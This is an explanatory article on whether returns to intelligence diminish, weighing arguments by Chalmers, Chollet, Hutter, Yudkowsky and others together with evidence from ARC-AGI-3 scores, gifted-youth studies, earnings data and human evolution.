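# Diminishing returns to intelligence and the practical power of superhuman AI

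## What does it mean to say that returns to intelligence diminish?

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much an artificial intelligence far more able than any human could do with its advantage. Some hold that each further step in intelligence adds less power over the world than the one before, so that even a vastly superhuman mind would gain only a little. Others reply that a machine also differs from a person in speed, memory, number of copies and quality of algorithms, and that each of these has its own returns.

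"Diminishing returns" is a term from economics. A farmer who spreads more and more fertiliser on one field gets a smaller extra harvest from each sack, although the total harvest keeps rising for a good while. Here the input is sacks of fertiliser and the output is tonnes of crop. "Returns to intelligence" has no fixed input and output, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind.

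The word "intelligence" is ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that AI researchers mostly measure capability, the share of some set of tasks that a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is capability per unit of input, or how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. A slow learner with decades of practice can be more capable than a quick learner who started last week. It is therefore safer to use "ability" for performance across cognitive tasks, whatever produces it, and "intelligence in the narrow sense" for Chollet's efficiency.

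### Four relations under one phrase

"Returns to intelligence" may mean how much resources add to ability, how much ability adds to success at a task, how much success adds to practical power, or how much ability helps produce more ability.

Each gain in ability can require far more resources than the last. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, and that each extra level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity. If every level takes ten times the computing power of the level below, returns to computing power diminish sharply, but we can't infer from this how useful each level is to whoever reaches it.

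What it means for returns to intelligence to diminish depends on the task. Checkers is a solved game, and a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve any further, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near*. In a job with many steps, returns can diminish on each step while still growing for the job as a whole. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an error at any step ruins the whole job, and errors occur independently. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about one job in 38,000. At 99 per cent per step it finishes 37 per cent of its jobs, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Now suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The first increase raises reliability per step from 90 to 99 per cent, a gain of nine percentage points, and the second adds only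 0.9 points. Yet the second increase adds 54 finished jobs in every hundred, compared with 37 for the first. A third would add only about nine, because few failures remain.

Practical power, meaning how far an agent can change outcomes in the world, is another separate matter. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back. He argues that experiments on living cells take calendar time, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His examples work well for discoveries that depend on new data. They apply less to contests, where a small advantage can win the whole prize, as when an inventor gets a patent by filing a week before a rival.

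People or machines may also use an AI's ability to build a more able AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the standard account of this relation in *The Singularity*, named for the point at which machine intelligence would begin to grow far beyond human intelligence. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that the argument confuses being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to do it. His evidence was that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had become much better at recognising speech and images without improving deep learning itself.

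The evidence is now dated, as Ord lists later cases in which AI systems designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems. But Walsh's distinction still holds, and Chalmers himself drew a similar one. Programming ability might reinforce itself and grow explosively while the ability to make peace, for example, barely improved, since nobody has established that the two rise together.

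### Slower growth and a ceiling

A ceiling is a level that output cannot pass, no matter how much the input grows. Saying that a ceiling exists is a stronger claim than saying that returns diminish, as two simple series show.

Walsh imagines an AI in which each generation improves by half as much as the generation before. If the first improvement is worth half the starting level, the total runs

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

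and creeps towards 2 without ever passing it. The system could improve itself for ever and never get beyond doubling. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

whose terms also shrink towards nothing, but whose total has no limit. The proof takes a line. One third and one quarter together exceed a half; so do the next four terms, and the next eight after those, so the total keeps picking up another half for as long as anyone cares to continue.

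A record of shrinking gains is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the early gains can look the same whether or not there is one. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Gains of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, which follow the harmonic pattern, match that sequence for the first two generations but compound without limit. The lack of a ceiling is still not much reason for comfort or alarm, because the harmonic version needs about 620 generations to double the starting level. How long a generation takes therefore matters a great deal, and the growth equations for self-improving AI bear on that question.

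Some limits are also higher than others. Ord distinguishes the limits of reasoning itself, which apply even to an optimal reasoner, from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. If an AI stops improving for lack of data, a successor might get past that limit with a different training method or source of information.

### Hardware and software

An AI's ability comes partly from hardware and partly from software. The hardware contribution is what the AI gains from more computing power, which allows faster running, more memory, more copies and longer training. The software contribution is what it gains from better algorithms, training methods and data when computing power is fixed. Researchers often multiply the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it and call the product "effective compute". A method that gets the same result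 from half the computation doubles effective compute on the same hardware.

A trained model doesn't fit neatly into this division between hardware and software. It is a file of numbers, so it is software in the everyday sense, but a developer makes it by running many computers for weeks or months. Whether a newer model's gain over an older one counts as hardware or software depends on what the developer changed. If the developer used the same method with ten times the training compute, the gain counts as hardware, even though the product is a new file. If a new method reached the old model's level with a tenth of the compute, the gain counts as software. In practice, developers change both at once, which makes the split hard to measure.

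The distinction matters because returns to one side can continue while returns to the other diminish. Yampolskiy argues that more memory or a faster processor will improve almost any system's performance, but that a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself. Chalmers stipulates that a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He adds that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. So even if gains in intelligence in the narrow sense soon ran out, gains in ability might not, because a system that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster will finish many tasks that a slower one must abandon.

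### The unit of output

Even with the input and the output named, the word "diminishing" depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess. Players and programs carry Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how their games will go. If one player leads another by D points, then

odds in the stronger player's favour = 10^(D/400)

so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw worth half a point to each side. Imagine a program that starts level with some fixed opponent and then gains 400 points in each of three successive periods.

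| Rating lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program improves at a constant pace when measured in rating points and exponentially when measured in odds, but its progress in points won has almost stopped by the last row. All three descriptions are correct, and they describe the same games. Ord notes that some papers contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, although the chess progress could equally be called exponential.

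Kelly's argument has the same difficulty. He writes that there is no evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence "no matter how you measure it", and that only the inputs to AI grow exponentially. Chess strength, measured in odds, is a counterexample. Kelly also reports that the experts he consulted agreed they had no metric for intelligence, and without one nobody can say whether its growth is exponential.

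Walsh and Chalmers both recognize that how fast intelligence appears to grow depends on how it is measured. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and he asks for growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, and he restricts the argument to measures that match intuition. Neither specifies which scale meets his requirement.

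Changing the scale is less likely to change whether growth has a ceiling than whether returns diminish. A quantity that grows without bound, for example, also does so on a logarithmic scale. But the same improvement can be unbounded on one scale and bounded on another. Ord compares the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake with the percentage of answers it gets right. The first can rise towards infinity, while the second can rise only to 100 per cent.

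The practical purpose usually determines which unit of output to use. The owner of a chess program who wants to win most games against one opponent should count points, and will find that returns diminish early. An engineer who can tolerate one failure in a thousand runs, but not one in a hundred, has good reason to want the improvement in the last row of the table. People can test the claim that returns to intelligence diminish once the input and the unit of output are specified. Until then, two people can accept all the same facts and still disagree about the claim.

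### How the objection arose

The objection began as a reply to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better ones. Good's argument doesn't specify a rate of improvement, and each machine might improve on its maker by less and less. In 2010 Chalmers listed this among several possible obstacles. Human intelligence might be near a limit, humans might be unable to start the process, the capacities that grow might not be the ones people care about, or disaster, scarce resources or a lack of will might stop the work. He thought diminishing gains were perhaps the most serious obstacle built into intelligence itself, although he expected motives to be a more likely obstacle overall. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder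 of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. In a summary of *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the research group AI Impacts judged that Allen had offered too little evidence that progress would be too slow, and that comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI were missing. Kelly's 2017 essay went further, asking what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies beyond humans at all. Chollet pressed a similar question in 2026.

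Defenders of the opposite view accept much of this. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity, that greater intelligence may not always translate into greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it denies that there is any reason for the plateau to lie near the human range, since humans left chimpanzees far behind despite having many cognitive limits.

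## Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and are humans close to it?

In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet argued that human intelligence is already fairly near its limit. The economist Noah Smith, who quotes the posts at length on his blog Noahpinion, calls them highly controversial. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He thinks it is a mistake to picture it as a quantity like height, which could keep rising until some future AI had an IQ of 10,000. He compares improving the ratio to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smart humans, he writes, aren't quite at the optimum individually, which implies that they are close. He grants that machines will also be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

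The ratio is the learning efficiency Chollet defined in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, so his claim is about intelligence in the narrow sense. Ord notes that the inputs could include training data, the system's prior knowledge, and the computing power used to train and run it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

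Such a ratio might have an optimum, as a guessing game shows. A player who must identify one card out of 1,024, all equally likely, by asking yes-or-no questions needs at least ten questions on average, because each answer can at best halve the number of cards left. A player who averages eleven questions can therefore improve very little, but one who averages a hundred can improve a lot. Similarly, if people extract 80 per cent of what their experience could teach them, a perfect learner would need 80 per cent as much experience to learn the same amount. If people extract 1 per cent, it would need only 1 per cent as much. Chollet gives no figure for the human share in the posts that Smith quotes, so "close" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

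Smith had made a similar suggestion a year before, that humans may be near the theoretical maximum in a few specialised activities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements from them. His evidence is that AI has become much better at mathematics and coding, while ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't seem much more intelligent. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because nobody has a good way to score lunch advice, and a listener might not notice if it became much better. Smith himself says that we don't know yet.

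### A maximum in theory

The best formal support for a bound comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, who uses a measure that he and Shane Legg had developed. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones.

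The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either. An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed so far, favors the shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. The calculation never finishes, so a real machine could only get closer and closer to AIXI without ever running it exactly.

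Hutter illustrates the idea with toy worlds. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, or only of checkers, a perfect player cannot improve. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end, but nobody can carry it out in practice. A chess world therefore has a ceiling, but its inhabitants could improve for a very long time without reaching it. Hutter adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, and possibly unlimited.

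This bound is less informative than it looks because it comes partly from the choice of measure, and any weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 has a maximum. Hutter points out that if I is a player's intelligence on his scale for chess, then 1/(1 − I) measures the same players but rises to infinity as they approach perfection. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at 0.5. But he allows that a tiny difference on the scale might decide which of two very advanced agents survives.

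The mathematics also doesn't establish how close humans are to the maximum. Hutter argues that if people were close to it, a machine with enormous computing power but human-like senses would be more intelligent than they are without being incomprehensible. People could even record its activities and follow them in slow motion. On whether humans are near-optimal at achieving goals, he writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He doubts it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series ends with us. Chollet can therefore rely on this theory for the existence of an optimum, but he needs separate evidence that humans are close to it.

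### Where an AI might stop improving

Ord's full list has six ceilings that an AI might meet, and the last column below shows whether each concerns hardware or software.

| Ceiling | What sets it | Hardware or software |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents | Neither, since it applies to any program on any machine |
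| Intelligence per unit of resources | Even with the best chips and algorithms, our solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | Hardware |
| The chip technology | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Hardware |
| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power | Software |
| Training data | Existing data lack much information about some fields, especially knowledge that people can't put into words | Software, though collecting more data may take instruments and time |
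| Earlier limits | Weaknesses of the AI that begins the process | Either |

Chollet's optimum belongs in the top row. It is a limit on how much any learner could learn from a given amount of experience. None of the other rows is particularly connected to the human level.

The rows also differ in how long they will probably last. A company can replace a type of algorithm, and chipmakers may move on from silicon, but nobody can add a star to the solar system. Ord complains that people often assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the top row, and so imagine the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. It might stop much lower, for instance because the system's growing complexity holds it back. A sceptic could therefore be right about a particular AI either because humans are near the limit of learning or because the AI gets stuck for reasons unrelated to humans.

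### The case that there is room above us

Yudkowsky had already argued with Chollet in 2017, when Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet's essay doesn't use the image of the ball, but several of Yudkowsky's replies apply to that image too.

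Yudkowsky's main test of an argument for a limit at the human level is whether it would also have put one at the level of chimpanzees. Chollet had written that every mind depends on its body, its environment and its culture. Yudkowsky answers that this was equally true of chimpanzees, and it didn't stop humans from being much smarter. Someone who studied only the smartest chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect rockets. He also argues that the fact that no better brain has evolved doesn't show that none is possible, since natural selection never produced an animal with wheels or steel bones, yet engineers use wheels and steel.

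The test works well against arguments that would prove too much, but it is weaker evidence that a lot of room for improvement remains. A sphere has the least surface for its volume. A cube of the same volume has about 24 per cent more, and a regular solid with twenty faces has about 6 per cent more. Going from the cube to the twenty-faced solid is a big improvement, but it leaves little room for more. The step from chimpanzees to humans may be similar. Hutter's series of worms, dogs and humans has the same weakness, because the size of past steps doesn't show how many more there will be.

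Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. It studied no human games and became far better than any human. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky notes that even the most talented person could not have reinvented the whole art of Go alone and then beaten its masters. He sees no strong reason to think that people are near the limit of reasoning or of doing science if centuries of effort left them so far from the limit in Go. He adds that anyone who thinks Go is a special case should say what makes it special.

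Chollet could respond by pointing to how much experience AlphaGo Zero needed. It played almost five million games in those three days, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The program was far better than us at Go, but probably much worse at converting experience into skill. AlphaGo Zero therefore refutes the idea that the best human performance is a ceiling, but not Chollet's claim about the ratio of skill to experience. That claim may matter little in practice, because the program won by getting far more experience than a person could.

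Yudkowsky also describes a fallacy he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Hutter's theorem and the speed of light both limit intelligence, but neither gives any reason to expect the limit to be low.

### Human errors

Psychologists have found many cases where people handle evidence badly, which one might not expect if people were close to an optimum. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly gives a positive result in 5 per cent of healthy people. They had to say how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, about one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Almost half answered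 95 per cent, and fewer than one in five got it right.

This is a large error on a question that matters in the participants' own profession, and fixing it seems to require more than better rounding of an already round ball. Hutter observes that behaviour researchers once called irrational often turns out to be rational once they identify the right goal, but that can't explain the doctors' error, because their goal was clear. Part of the failure does come from how people handle an unfamiliar format. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later found that about three quarters of students solved the problem when it described numbers of people instead of percentages.

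It's also unclear how much such errors bear on Chollet's ratio. They concern drawing conclusions from stated probabilities, while he is talking about learning new tasks from a few examples, and a person might be poor at the first but excellent at the second. The errors do count against the broader claim that humans are near-optimal thinkers.

### No free lunch

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell accepts that humans are close to optimal at learning from few examples, but denies that this makes them near-optimal in general. He relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm does better than any other on average over all possible problems.

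A small example shows why the theorem is true. A predictor sees the first two of three coin flips and must guess the third. Any first two results can be followed by heads or tails, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. "Always guess heads" does as well as "repeat the last result" or "guess the opposite", and a rule that does better than another on some sequences must do worse on others.

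Towell concludes that humans are close to the ceiling on the kinds of problems that evolution tested and far from it on others. Our ancestors had to keep track of a few companions, a few landmarks and the few steps in using a tool. Minds suited to such problems may be badly suited to problems in which thousands of things interact at once, such as predicting how a protein folds.

The theorem can't bear the weight he puts on it, because it gives every possible problem equal weight, including all the ones with no pattern whatsoever. The real world has a lot of structure. Yudkowsky makes this point in the MIRI reply, because in 2017 it was Chollet who used the theorem, to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is a rule for predicting a possibly biased coin, known as Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives

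chance of heads next = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A predictor that assigns equal probability to every sequence, as the theorem assumes, would still give 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. It does no worse than Laplace's rule across all possible sequences, but it is useless wherever the past is a guide to the future.

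So in a structured world some learners are more general than others, and Yudkowsky ranks them. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is right only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would go on giving heads a one-in-three chance. Above the person is Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a short program could generate. It is also the prediction method inside AIXI, and no computer can run it in full.

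This ranking is a problem for both sides of the argument. Someone who tested Laplace's rule only on biased coins would conclude that it was almost perfect. They would be right about biased coins, because after a couple of hundred flips even a predictor who had known the bias from the start would have hardly any advantage over the rule. But on the repeating pattern, the rule stays about 92 per cent as uncertain as someone who knows nothing, while a person soon predicts nearly every flip. Humans might likewise be close to the optimum on the kinds of problem they have thought to test themselves on, and far from it on others. Towell could have made his case this way without the theorem, but he would then need evidence about which problems the world contains and how well people do on them.

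Chollet's 2026 claim about a best conversion ratio also assumes a structured world, in which some problems matter more than others, as Yudkowsky told him in 2017. If all possible problems counted equally, every learner would perform equally well and there would be no optimum to be near.

### The ARC-AGI results

The best-known attempt to measure learning efficiency is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that Chollet designed and the ARC Prize Foundation runs. The tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the human results for the earlier versions. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each task that made it into the set, without training.

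In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the player faces an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants and 135 environments. According to The Decoder, a model's score is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people divided by the number the model takes, squared and capped at the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

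*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark of the same name in March, when humans could solve all the environments and the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. Two newer models did no better in May (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*), but scores then rose very fast.

| Date (2026) | Model | Official or Standard harness | With the developer's own memory features |
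|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9 per cent, also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In November the ARC Prize results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The page doesn't name the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, so these figures probably belong with the right-hand column.

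The squaring makes the rise in score look steeper than the rise in efficiency. If a model were equally inefficient on every level, a score of 0.50 per cent would mean about fourteen times as many actions as the human baseline, and 62.7 per cent about 1.3 times as many. That is still an elevenfold improvement within six months. The gap between people and machines, which has now closed, was never a sign that human learning was near an optimum, though in March one could have taken it as a sign that human learning was special.

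Some of the gain may come from preparation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Such training raises ability without raising intelligence in the narrow sense. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

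The difference between the harnesses is also awkward for Chollet's argument because he treats memory as separate from intelligence, yet Astra gained 37 points on his benchmark when the software around it retained more information. He doesn't regard this as cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general-purpose settings if they are open to all customers and weren't made for the test.

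Extra thinking had a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's Standard score was 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model thought more and needed fewer actions. If more thinking lets a system learn more from each move, the conversion ratio depends partly on computing power, and Chollet can't treat speed as a separate matter. Hutter had concluded on theoretical grounds that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

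The scores are little help in judging whether humans are near the optimum. The designers adjusted the difficulty by testing the games on people, so the set contains no games that people can't solve, and the cap on scores hides any lead over the human baseline. The action counts are more useful. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so the median tester is not at the minimum on those levels. However, Astra was trained on far more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's claim was about smart humans, not median ones. To test his claim directly, someone would have to work out the fewest actions in which any player could discover each game's rules and win, like the ten questions for 1,024 cards, and see how close the best human players come.

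## What do differences among humans and the evolution of the brain show?

Researchers have looked for diminishing returns to intelligence both in the differences among people, some of whom are much more able than others, and in their evolution from animals with far smaller brains. If returns to ability ran out somewhere below the best human minds, the very clever should do no better in life than the fairly clever. If each improvement to a brain were much harder to achieve than the last, human evolution should have slowed down as it went on.

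### Differences within the top one per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, follows more than 5,000 talented young Americans through their lives. Most joined at about 13 after taking the SAT, a university entrance test for students several years older. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) covers more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, whom the researchers divided into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than people in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 per cent. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population.

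SMPY and a similar programme at Duke University also followed children whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top one in 10,000. These children achieved more than other gifted children and far more than the general population.

| Outcome | General population | Duke sample (259 people) | SMPY sample (320 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 37% | 44% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 9% | 15% |

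High scorers also tend to get more education, which might explain their success. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park et al., 2008) checked this by grouping 1,586 SMPY participants by their highest degree. The share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13 among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike.

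These results count against a threshold, a level of ability above which more makes no difference. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews research on the same idea in creativity and finds little consistent support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and their estimates of where it lay differed. But the lack of a threshold doesn't rule out diminishing returns.

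In 2021, Brown, Wai and the psychologist Christopher Chabris combined four representative samples, with 48,558 people from the United States and Britain, to test whether cognitive ability relates to occupational, educational, health and social outcomes in a straight line or a curve. Most relationships were either close to a straight line or close to nothing, and nearly all the curvature was too slight to matter in practice. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome. For job performance, *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which only 5 to 6 per cent of studies found a curve. However, a representative sample contains few people of extremely high ability. Of the 48,558 people, we would expect about 490 to be in the top 1 per cent and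 about five to be in the top 0.01 per cent.

An easy test can also create the appearance of a threshold. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability. If SMPY had tested its participants at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, and the later differences in their careers would have looked unrelated to ability. Easy outcomes have the same effect, so a researcher who counted only bachelor's degrees would miss most of the differences that show up in patents.

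### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

One well-known result does suggest diminishing returns. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the later wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one person in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for prestige, which differs among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament without corresponding differences in ability.

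The Swedish study conflicts with SMPY partly because it measured the ability of people who were already successful, whereas SMPY measured the later success of people chosen for their ability. Suppose that out of 10,000 men, 100 are brilliant and 1,500 are merely clever, and that 5 per cent of the brilliant and 2 per cent of the clever reach a top job. The brilliant men are two and a half times as likely to reach one, but they fill only five of the 35 jobs because there are so few of them.

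Small numbers alone don't produce a plateau, though. For average ability to stay flat, the brilliant must be roughly as over-represented at €60,000 as at €120,000, so their relative advantage has to stop growing at some income. Luck could have this effect. The Oikofuge blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which simulated competitors go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. A lucky start helps the moderately skilled much more than the most skilled, who succeed often anyway. The moderately skilled are also more numerous, so the biggest winners end up less skilled on average than the people just behind them.

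The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. The Finnish army gives conscripts a similar test. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft using scores for 476,000 men, found that the relationship between ability and earnings became steeper near the top.

| Position in earnings | Average position in ability (Finland) |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th percentile |
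| 90th percentile | 68th percentile |
| Top percentile | 80th percentile |

Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same. Terviö suggests that the two countries might differ in how they separate wages from capital income, or that future high earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he calls the difference a mystery. Test ceilings are an unlikely explanation, because the Swedish plateau lies well below the top score on the nine-point scale that both armies use to summarise the results. The top score covers about 4 per cent of men, so the scale can't distinguish between members of the group that SMPY studied.

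Income is also an indirect measure of what ability can do, because family connections and bargaining affect it, and a brilliant person may prefer mathematics to banking. Inventing depends more directly on solving problems. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median.

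### Leaders and chief executives

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied this kind of evidence to AI in 2022. They reasoned that if more information processing still brought large gains at the human level, people with much more of it than average should have a distinct advantage as leaders and chief executives. In the figures they cited, however, chief executives were only about one standard deviation above the mean. They therefore expected that an AI with superhuman processing might have little advantage in long-term planning, although it could be far better than people at narrower tasks.

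One reply is that companies select leaders for many traits at once. In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer reported that the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, but in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Similarly, in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) followed 714 graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields also differed from the rest in interests, values and personality, and Wai and Brown note that they worked longer hours.

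Selection on many traits can hide the value of any one of them. Suppose a company could find the best candidate in a million, and that a candidate's quality is the sum of 20 independent traits of equal importance. The winner would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean in total quality. But the expected lead on any single trait, including ability, would be only

4.75/√20 ≈ 1.06 standard deviations

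which is about the level that Barak and Edelman found. In this model each extra point of ability is worth exactly as much as the last, so the modest scores of leaders are no evidence that returns diminish. They are evidence that ability is a small part of what gets someone to the top, and that part of Barak and Edelman's argument survives.

The other reply is that people differ too little in ability for it to stand out against their other traits. In the same model, a candidate who was average on 19 traits but 20 standard deviations above the mean in ability would have a total about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, almost level with the best in a million, but no such person exists. Barak conceded that something different might happen at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but he saw no evidence for it.

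### The evolution of the human brain

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human ancestry as evidence about larger differences in ability. If each gain in ability had required exponentially more natural selection, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky points out that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain. He admits that the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified", but says a more careful version leads to roughly the same conclusion.

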